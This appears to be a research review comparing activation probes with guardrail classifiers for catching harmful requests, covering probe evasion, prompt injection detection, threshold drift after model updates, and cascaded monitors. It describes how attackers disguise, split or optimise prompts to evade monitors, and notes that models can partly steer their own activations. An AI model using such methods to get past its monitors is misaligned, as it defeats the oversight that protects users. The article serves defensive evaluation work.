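Someone might disguise a request for malware so well that a small guardrail model can't recognize it. If the frontier model writes the malware anyway, it must have decoded the request, and its activations must contain the result. Supporters of probes conclude that disguising the text doesn't disguise the activations.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) adds that a probe gives the defender information the attacker lacks. An attacker without white-box access can't see the activations or check how a change in wording affects them.

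This argument works only if the probe has learned to recognise the meaning of a request, or something else the model needs to answer it. A probe may instead have learned something that often accompanies harmful requests in its training data, such as blunt wording. An attacker can then evade the probe by rewording the request and still get the answer.

### Evidence in favour

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, compared simple probes with strong text classifiers. The probes were competitive in accuracy, false positives and performance on unfamiliar data, and they were more robust to attacks regardless of the attacker's level of access. The two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, so each should catch some of what the other misses.

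More recently, Khatri and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Each probe was a small neural network that read the last layer's activations at the final token. On AEGIS 2.0, a collection of conversations labelled for hazards, the probe had an F1 score of 83.5, against 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers, it scored 82.7, slightly below WildGuard's 84.4. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 each have more than 500 times as many weights as the probe, but the probe had trained on examples from the collections used in the tests.

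The probe's best score, 99.1, was on the WildJailbreak collection, but the team used only the prompts that stated their aim plainly, so the score doesn't measure how well the probe detects jailbreaks. They left tests against attackers for future work. Their results are good evidence that activations contain information about harm, but they don't test whether activations still contain it when a prompt's aim is disguised.

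### Reading a pattern and using it

A probe's high score shows that some pattern in the activations tends to accompany harmful prompts, but not that the model uses this pattern when it writes its answer. Activations reflect a text's language, topic, tone and length as well as its meaning, and the probe may have learned any of these.

To find out whether the model uses a pattern, researchers have to alter the pattern during the computation and see whether the answer changes. If they remove a supposed harmfulness pattern and the model still refuses exactly as before, it probably wasn't relying on that pattern.

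A monitor can be useful without this kind of proof. A shop guard who watches for heavy coats in summer may catch many thieves, though nobody needs a coat to steal. But thieves who learn this can leave their coats at home, which wouldn't help them against a guard who watches for people pocketing goods.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that read activations while the model wrote its answer and detected harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 missed. Llama Guard 3 judged 80 answers from each of two models under attack and flagged none, although 70 to 100 per cent of them contained harmful content. The probe seems to have detected a feature that often accompanies harmful answers, rather than the harm itself.

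The researchers then took ten cases in which the probe had not raised an alarm and replaced the harmful request with a harmless one. The probe raised an alarm in nine. It had apparently learned to recognise the words a model uses when it begins to comply, whatever the request. The probe did catch what a text classifier missed, but it might have missed an answer that began differently.

### Learning the style of the training data

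In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion weights. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes were about 99 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0 and 43 per cent of harmful prompts from two other collections.

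To find out what the probes had learned, the team had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, false alarms fell to between 0 and 17 per cent, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. A program that only counted words and short phrases separated the original collections almost as well as the probes.

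The training data made this mistake easy because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources with different styles. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes did well on datasets they weren't trained on, used one model to write both kinds of example.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measures how much better training data can improve probes' performance. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request. The researchers tested probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion weights, acting as agents in simulated banking, office, chat and travel applications.

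They first showed that the usual test proves little, because a classifier can do well on it without seeing the words or the activations. In that test, attacks arrive at predictable points in a task and usually make the text longer. A classifier given only seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest document, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

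The researchers then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moment in the same task without an attack, and notices formatted like an attack. In applications the probes had trained on, the typical false alarm rate fell from 59 to 17 per cent for the unattacked moments and from 95 to 11 per cent for the notices. False alarms also fell in new applications, but there the probes caught 58 per cent of attacks that lacked the usual formatting, down from 89 per cent.

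### Same topic, different purpose

A security team analysing malware after a break-in and a criminal adapting the same malware will use much of the same vocabulary in their requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes could tell such requests apart, using 450 pairs that each contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them.

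Schwarz trained probes for five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95 per cent of harmful requests. On a broad test, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. They flagged at most 1.2 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming words, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40 to 80 per cent of such prompts.

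On the main set of 70 pairs, the AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The probes still caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones, with the probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocking 69 of 70. The harmful request scored higher in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, so the probes had learned something about purpose, but scores varied so much from pair to pair that no single threshold worked well. Other kinds of probe trained on the same data blocked at most 21 per cent of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

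The activations did contain the distinction that the probes had failed to learn. When Schwarz trained new probes for three of the models on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the AUROCs rose to between 0.98 and 0.995. As with prompt injections, performance depended heavily on the choice of training examples. But neither a probe nor a text classifier can verify that a user has permission to analyse the malware.

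Some monitors have to apply a written rule. If a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days and the company kept some for 400, a monitor should flag the case, but not if someone removes the rule from its input. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a probe on Llama 3.2 1B. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 with the right rule, and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from an unrelated field. Results were similar on four other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

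The probe seems to have learned mainly how bad a situation sounds. A pattern that separates positive from negative film reviews scored 0.914 on the same cases.

The team then built a harder test from 200 sets, each with two rules and two cases. Each case broke one rule but not the other, so a monitor had to consider the rule and the case together. Existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and retraining raised the best score to only 0.67. Guardrail models did no better than the existing probes. Even LPG, which Li and colleagues designed to follow whatever policy it receives, scored 0.535. A general model with 8 billion weights scored 0.849 on a sample of the cases when it reasoned step by step, but 0.507 when it had to answer immediately.

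### Prompts written to get past the safeguards

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested probes and a guardrail model on the same 800 prompts. An automated search had optimised these prompts to make Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion weights, comply with harmful requests. The guardrail model blocked 786 of them. A probe on one of Vicuna's middle layers blocked 30, and a probe on an early layer blocked none.

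The middle-layer probe caught 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain wording, so it had learned to detect some kind of harm. But the search changed the activations along with the text. When the search was aimed at this probe, all 300 prompts it produced scored below the threshold. Most of the 800 shared prompts came from searches aimed at other safeguards or at none, and the probe missed nearly all of those too. The early-layer probe had mostly learned to distinguish topics. It separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

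This is the clearest evidence against the claim that disguising the text leaves the activations recognisable. But the guardrail had 8 billion weights, more than the model it protected, so the result doesn't show that guardrail models are better in general. The argument for probes is strongest when the guardrail is too small to interpret text that the main model can interpret. The guardrail's advantage also depended on the attack. With a second method, 19 per cent of attempts succeeded against the guardrail, compared with 21 per cent against the middle-layer probe and 22 per cent with no safeguard.

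A monitor can also recognise harmful intent and still miss the attacks that matter. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a monitor that reads attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each token draws on the others. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, each in a plain and a disguised version. The model answered 5 of the plain requests and 27 of the disguised ones.

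Among the disguised requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. A randomly chosen success had only a 22 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. At a threshold that flagged about 6 per cent of harmless prompts, the monitor blocked 31 of the failures and only four of the successes. Scores based on several other internal signals also tended to be lower for the successful requests.

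Karne found a similar problem in guardrail models, which did worst on the requests the main model was willing to answer. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that disguising a request weakens the signs of harm that the monitor uses and separately makes the model more likely to comply. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 27 successes and the automated judges often disagreed about what counted as a success. On another model, Mistral, the scores had almost no relation to success.

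On Llama, training the monitor to predict whether an attack would succeed largely solved the problem. Its AUROC on disguised requests rose from 0.22 to 0.93, and it still reached 0.875 on kinds of disguise left out of training.

The original monitor did no better than guessing when the team encoded both the harmful and the harmless prompts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument for probes, because a model of this size may not have understood the encoded prompts either.

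An adversary can shift activations as well as text. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues found that models could partly shift their own activations in a chosen direction after seeing labelled examples (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, 2025).

### Training both monitors on the same examples

Four of these teams also trained a simple text classifier, which counts words or short strings of letters, on the same examples as a probe or similar monitor. The table compares the results.

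| Test | Internal monitor | Word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Collections left out of training (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Same-topic pairs, after training on broad data (AUROC) | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Same-topic pairs, after training on other pairs (AUROC) | 0.98–0.995 | about 0.95 |
| Predicting which jailbreaks succeed (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Successful injections caught in new applications, with the old threshold | 82% | 38% |
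| Successful injections caught in new applications, with a threshold set on their own traffic | 74% | 87% |

The probes did better in most of these tests, especially on unfamiliar data without any adjustment. But a program that counts words is a weak baseline, and a guardrail model that accounts for sentence meaning should do considerably better. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that they did not compare their probes with trained text detectors.

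Anthropic's comparison on biological weapons questions is more informative because it tested probes against full classifiers trained on the same prompts. It supports the view that probes perform well for the compute they use, though the larger classifiers still did better.

### Small models and frontier models

Most of the failures come from open models with fewer than 35 billion weights, and some of the probes were trained on very little data. Sadhu and colleagues used as few as ten pairs of examples for each kind of rule. A frontier model probably represents finer distinctions, and its developer can train probes on far more varied examples, so some of these failures may not occur there.

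Probing a larger model did not by itself solve the problem. Wang and colleagues' probes caught fewer unfamiliar harmful prompts on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion-parameter one. In Schwarz's test, the largest model had the highest AUROC on the same-topic pairs, but its probe still blocked 48 of 70 legitimate requests.

Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in commercial use, often missed cyberattack requests rewritten as stories. This is some evidence that changing the form of a request can also hide it from a probe on a much more capable model.

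## Can a probe be patched as easily as a guardrail model?

If someone finds an attack that a probe misses, the developer can retrain the probe on examples of the attack, which is quicker than retraining a guardrail model the same way. But because a probe depends on one particular model, the developer has to check the probe again whenever that model changes, even without a new attack.

### Retraining each kind of monitor

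Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of a newly reported jailbreak. To patch a guardrail model, the developer adds these texts to the training data and fine-tunes a model that may have several billion weights. To patch a probe, the developer runs the variants through the frontier model, adds the resulting activations to those stored from earlier examples, and refits the probe. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has only 8,193 parameters, so refitting it might take minutes on an ordinary computer.

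Stored activations take up far more space than text. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces about 16 kilobytes of activations per token, at two bytes per number. A conversation of 1,000 tokens needs about 16 megabytes, compared with about 5 kilobytes for its text. To save space, the developer can store just the average activations for each conversation, but then it can't later switch to a probe that scores tokens separately. Or it can keep only the text and recompute the activations, which it must do anyway once the frontier model has changed.

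Quicker training may not shorten the whole patch much, because the other steps stay the same. Anthropic spent several weeks on its August biology update, for example, and would still have had to rewrite the rules and consult experts if it had been patching a probe.

The two methods differ more in how widely a developer can reuse a patch. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which presents a standalone guardrail model, points out that probes can't protect closed models or a mixture of models from different suppliers. A company that sends some requests to Claude and others to Gemini can screen both with one guardrail model, but it can't read either model's activations.

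### When the model underneath changes

Developers often update a model that is already in service. They may fine-tune it or quantize it (store its weights with less precision to save memory). *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how such updates affect probes that aren't retrained.

Duan trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion weights. Each probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information, or requests the model should refuse. Duan then applied 12 updates to the models and ran the old probes on the new activations. Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The others used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. With different layers and training runs, this made 2,520 tests. In the table, a drop in AUROC of at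 least 0.05 counts as large, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | about −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave the activations nearly the same too. Fine-tuning is not meant to preserve outputs, but it rarely destroyed the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. The information had moved to a different direction from the one the old probe used.

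Large drops occurred in 57 per cent of tests of probes for personal information, 36 per cent for harmful requests and 8 per cent for requests the model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may partly explain the high rate for those probes. Across all updates, including quantization, the median loss of recall for harmful requests was 10 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

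### A correct ranking with the wrong threshold

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks requests, not on its threshold, so it can stay the same while a deployed probe starts making many more mistakes.

Suppose a probe flags scores above 2.33. A harmless request scores 1.5 and a harmful one scores 3, so the probe gets both right. An update to the frontier model then raises every score by 1. The harmful request still scores higher, at 4, but the harmless one now scores 2.5, so the probe flags it too.

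The table extends this example to many requests. It assumes that scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve centered on 0 and scores for harmful requests follow one centered on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Before the update | All scores rise by 1 | All scores fall by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Harmful requests caught | 75% | 95% | 37% |

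In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found both kinds of failure in real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and kept both fixed when they replaced the model with a later public version. They made 18 such comparisons on models with up to 9 billion weights.

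In ten comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, although none of the 18 probes had a problem by Duan's criteria. The largest rise was between the base version of Mistral 7B, which had learned only to continue text, and its chat version, on which the probe flagged 15.1 per cent of harmless prompts instead of 1.0 per cent. Its AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In another comparison, between two chat versions of Mistral 7B, recall fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent while AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Users would probably report false positives but not missed harmful prompts.

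Eight of the ten rises came from the first group of nine comparisons, which were mostly between a base model and its chat version. Turning a base model into a chat model changes it more than most models change after release. In the second group, mainly updates to chat models, the false positive rate doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

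Safety training seems especially likely to disturb a probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety examples. After 25 training steps, the probe's false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with one set of safety examples. This result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that a developer who patches a frontier model by training it to refuse more requests may also have to repair its probe.

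### Resetting the threshold and realigning the probe

The simplest repair is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1 per cent of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false positive rate back to within 2 per cent of its target in all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group. This repair needs no new labels and doesn't change the probe's weights.

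Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old recall. In the comparison where false positives had risen to 15.1 per cent, the probe caught 39.6 per cent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 per cent after the reset. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless requests the service receives and be protected from tampering. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. When ten of the prompts were harmful and had very high scores, the reset probe caught less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

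Harmless prompts can't show whether the probe has stopped detecting one category of harm. In some of Shire and Kim's tests, an attacker who controlled the model update made the probe miss more harmful prompts from one category, while its AUROC and estimated false positive rate looked normal. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the problem. A developer should therefore keep both harmless and labelled harmful prompts for checking a probe after an update.

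A new threshold can't help if the update has damaged the probe's ranking of examples, as many of Duan's fine-tuning updates did. In Duan's repair, called realignment, the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix A that converts each new activation, h, into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores Ah. For a linear probe with weights w, w·(Ah) equals (Aᵀw)·h, so the developer can replace w with Aᵀw, and the probe takes no more compute to run than before.

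In 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. That isn't a demanding standard, but recovery was usually much better. For example, probes for harmful requests returned to an AUROC of about 0.95, the same as before the updates.

But realignment doesn't reliably correct the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix on 27 updates, including nine of their own fine-tuning runs. The false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. After realigning a probe, a developer still has to measure its false positive rate and may have to reset the threshold.

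### Moving a probe to another model

A developer replacing its whole model might also want to keep a probe. This is easiest if the new model descends from the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes from four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on two descendants of each, a chat model and a distilled model that had learned to reason by training on another model's written reasoning.

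In the descendants, the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The old probes still worked about as well, with changes in AUROC between −0.011 and +0.027. If rotation were the only change, a 30-degree turn would leave a probe with cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the available separation between safe and unsafe prompts. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of that separation, probably because part of the rotation was into directions that the probes ignore.

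Thresholds were again less reliable than rankings. On the distilled models, the probes flagged between 38 and 68 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with between 29 and 42 per cent on the base models.

Moving a probe between unrelated models is harder, because each model arranges its activations differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both use 4,096 numbers per token, but the 500th number in one is unrelated to the 500th in the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that ordinary probes for answering trivia questions did no better than guessing when moved between these two models.

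Their solution resembles describing a town by its distances from London, Paris and Rome instead of by its position on one particular map. They chose 300 or 600 example texts, which they call anchors, and ran them through each model. They then described every new text by how far its activations were from those of each anchor, measured as an angle:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| × |v|))

Here u is the new text's activations from all layers, joined into one vector, and v is the same for an anchor. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A question about explosives might be at 30 degrees to an anchor about bombs and 70 degrees to one about baking. If the angles are similar in a new model, a probe trained on the first model's angles should work on the new one too. The developer only has to run the anchors through the new model once, without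 labels.

Bakker and Louizos trained such probes to predict whether Llama Guard 3 would judge a model's answer unsafe. The table shows their AUROC on two collections of prompts.

| Model on which the probe ran | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Other models in the original group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
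| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three models belong to families outside the original group. Their BeaverTails scores are uncertain because they gave very few unsafe answers, but ToxicChat scores also fell sharply on two of them. Recall fell more than AUROC. In a related test on BeaverTails, moving a probe to another model reduced AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840, and recall at a 10 per cent false positive rate from 82 to 61 per cent. Most deployed monitors need a false positive rate much lower than 10 per cent.

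A transferred probe can also fail for no obvious reason. When probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem were transferred to GPT-OSS, they scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, though a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79. A developer needs labelled examples from the new model to discover such a failure, and could use the same examples to train a new probe.

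Anchors look more useful for ordinary updates. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, the AUROC of standard probes fell by 5 to 10 points out of 100. Anchored probes lost 3 to 4 points on the smaller model and about 1 point or less on the larger one.

### Editing rules

These repairs help a probe keep detecting the same thing. To change what it detects, a developer normally has to collect examples and retrain it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the developer can often edit a rule instead. The idea comes from intrusion-detection systems such as Snort, which check network traffic against rules that security teams write and share.

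GAVEL first detects 23 simple features of a conversation, such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling someone to click on something. For each feature, the team had GPT-4.1 write a few hundred short examples. They asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the feature, recorded its activations, and trained one small neural network on them to recognise all 23 features.

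Rules then combine the features with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for tax scams requires both a threat and a discussion of tax, so an accountant's question about a tax return won't trigger it. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away information, can be written as:

create content AND (tell someone to click OR ask someone to provide something OR personal information)

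If this rule blocks too many ordinary newsletters, the developer can delete the first option in the brackets without any retraining. GAVEL's rules are also easy to read. The rule for election propaganda covers any content about electoral politics that the model creates, so a reader can see that it might block a school essay.

On Mistral 7B, GAVEL had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each of nine kinds of misuse and flagged at most 2 per cent of harmless conversations on related topics. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse flagged 7 per cent on average. But GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's training examples and these test conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8 per cent of ordinary conversations from one other collection and 0.8 per cent from another, and the first figure is far too high for a widely used product. One reason may be that GAVEL usually looks for features anywhere in a conversation.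 For example, someone who asks about tax and later requests a threatening speech for a story's villain would satisfy the tax-scam rule.

Editing a rule can't fix an attack that hides the features themselves, either. The developer has to improve the neural network, or add a feature and retrain it. The example texts and rules can be reused with another model, as Rozenfeld and colleagues showed with four models of 4 to 8 billion weights, but the developer has to train the network on each model's own activations. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported in July that the team was presenting GAVEL, still a research project, at the Black Hat security conference.

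### Changing the examples

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) avoids training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts, along with the activations that an ordinary language model produces for them. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the stored prompts with the most similar activations and uses their labels to classify the new one, giving closer matches more weight.

Suppose a prompt's three closest examples are a forbidden prompt at a distance of 0.2, an allowed one at 0.25 and another forbidden one at 0.5. Each is weighted by 1 divided by its distance, so the weights are 5, 4 and 2. The forbidden examples have 7 of the total weight of 11, so the prompt's score is 0.64. The real system uses the 13 closest examples in each of nine layers. Layers that better separate forbidden from allowed prompts have more influence, and a small text-comparison model provides a second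 assessment.

The developer changes the policy by replacing the examples. For instance, a company could put questions about medicines in the forbidden group, then move them to the allowed group once it has hired a pharmacist. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that building a new bank of examples takes under ten seconds, and that the system matched or outperformed fine-tuned guardrail models across six subjects. If the language model changes, the developer only has to run the 100 examples through the new model.

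But a hundred examples can't represent every kind of request. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard on prompts from the AEGIS 2.0 collection. On short prompts, kNNGuard's AUROC was 0.75 with one model and 0.81 with another. Shire and Kim's linear probes reached about 0.92 on the same collection after training on thousands of prompts, though they used larger models.

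Long prompts caused more trouble. The part of kNNGuard that compares activations had an average AUROC of 0.74 on short prompts but 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, because length itself changes the activations and every example in the bank was short. Ronchetti added a second bank for longer prompts, which raised that part's AUROC to 0.72 and the whole system's from 0.72 to 0.89. The patch required only better examples, but someone first had to notice that long prompts were a problem.

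### What each patch requires

As long as the frontier model stays the same, a probe is at least as easy to patch as a guardrail model. Each change to the frontier model adds work on the probe, so any advantage shrinks for a developer that updates its models often. A guardrail model that reads answers also needs to be rechecked when a new frontier model words its answers differently, but it seldom needs retraining from scratch.

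The table compares the main kinds of patch. The times are rough estimates, except for the kNNGuard figure, and they don't include the time needed to find the attack and test the patch.

| Patch | Data | Time | Access | Retesting | Reuse across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a guardrail model | Labelled texts, including variants of the attack | Hours or days | Text, and the guardrail's weights | Recall, false positives and threshold | Works with any model that exchanges text |
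| Edit the policy of a guardrail that reads one | A few sentences, plus test cases | Minutes | Text | Whether verdicts follow the new wording | Works with any model that exchanges text |
| Retrain a probe | Labelled texts and their activations from the current model | Minutes, plus the time to compute activations | Activations of the model in service | Recall, false positives and threshold, and again after each model update | Often keeps its ranking on close descendants; unreliable elsewhere |
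| Reset a probe's threshold | About 1,000 trusted harmless prompts | Minutes | Activations of the updated model | False positives, and recall for each type of harm | Needs a new threshold for each model |
| Edit a GAVEL rule | None if the features already exist | Minutes | The rule file; activations to run it | Recall and false positives of the changed rule | Rules and example texts carry over; the detector needs retraining |
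| Change kNNGuard's examples | About 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts | Under 10 seconds to build the bank | Activations of any suitable open model | Recall and false positives, including on long prompts | Examples carry over; their activations need recomputing |

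## Why do deployed systems combine the two?

A developer that can read its own model's activations can run a probe on every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a guardrail model, which costs far more to run. This arrangement is called a cascade, and Anthropic uses one to protect its most capable public models.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

If the probe costs c1 per conversation, the guardrail model costs c2, and the probe escalates a share e of conversations to the guardrail model, the average cost is

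cost = c1 + e × c2

For example, a guardrail model with 8 billion weights adds about 11 per cent to the computation of a 70-billion-weight model if it reads every conversation. If a probe that uses negligible computation passes 2 per cent of conversations to the guardrail model, the guardrail model adds about 0.2 per cent.

Some recall is lost in exchange. Suppose the system blocks a conversation only if both monitors flag it. Then

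overall recall = r1 × r2

where r1 is the share of harmful conversations that the probe escalates, and r2 is the share of those that the guardrail model catches. With recalls of 98 and 95 per cent, the cascade catches 93 per cent. Out of 100 harmful conversations, the probe lets two through and the guardrail model misses about five of the other 98. A better guardrail model could catch those five, but not the two it never receives.

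The developer should therefore set the probe to flag too much. Flagging 2 per cent of harmless conversations would be far too much if the probe blocked users directly, but in a cascade users notice nothing unless the guardrail model also flags the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares a flag from the probe to passing a request to a manager instead of declining it.

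The table shows the effect of moving the probe's threshold, assuming that the probe's scores follow two bell curves, as in the earlier threshold example, and that the guardrail model always catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations it receives.

| Conversations escalated | Probe's recall | Overall recall | Guardrail cost, compared with reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 79% | 75% | 0.05% |
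| 0.5% | 94% | 89% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 98% | 93% | 2% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 95% | 10% |

Raising the share of conversations escalated from 0.05 to 2 per cent catches 18 more of every 100 attacks. Raising it from 2 to 10 per cent catches only about two more, although it means escalating five times as many conversations.

### From separate checks to a cascade

The classifiers Anthropic described in 2025 checked inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) reports that attackers could exploit this separation. Some spread a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking input. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question.

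These tricks often make the model's answers worse. When the team tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and to 32 per cent with the other. Because the two results differed so much, the team worried that attackers could find disguises that do even less damage.

The exchange classifier reads the question and answer together to catch such attacks, but it costs more to run than the pair it replaced. The team first tried to reduce this cost with a cascade of two text classifiers. They built the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one cost about a third as much to run. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, and it escalated about 10 per cent of traffic to the larger one.

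If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, this cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that because it runs on every conversation, so any further large reduction had to come from the first stage.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but the newer, more efficient Haiku classifier would have cut compute threefold even without a cascade. Attackers found serious failures at about the same rate as before, five in 569,000 queries. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

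### What the probe adds

The team then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the frontier model. The probe scores a conversation as the model writes, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one began with the same words, and training penalised errors at every token equally, the probe would learn to give those words a 50 per cent probability of harm, even though nothing harmful had happened yet.

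To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens and gave the penalty at each position t a weight of

weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / the sum of exp(z(s)) over all positions s

Here z(t) is the average score at position t. If the averages at three points in a conversation are −4, −4 and 3, the last one receives 99.8 per cent of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, the probe is barely penalised for treating its beginning as harmless. If it is harmless, nearly all the penalty comes from the false alarm at the end.

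The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used in training. They set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. Attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4 per cent of the time. That probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku.

The probe did worse without the averaging or the weighting, and worst without either. It also did worse when it read fewer layers, or when the averaging window was much shorter or longer than 16 tokens.

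But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block users on its own. Combining its score with the Haiku classifier's score stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped much less.

### The production system

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and escalates those above its threshold to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines both scores:

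final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two monitors therefore don't both have to flag an exchange. If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 1.75, which corresponds to an 85 per cent probability of harm. A high probe score can outweigh a low score from a classifier that the attacker has fooled. The classifier can't always make up for a fooled probe, because it doesn't run on exchanges that score below the probe's threshold.

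The table compares the four systems that the team tested. It gives compute relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Compute | Serious failures per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

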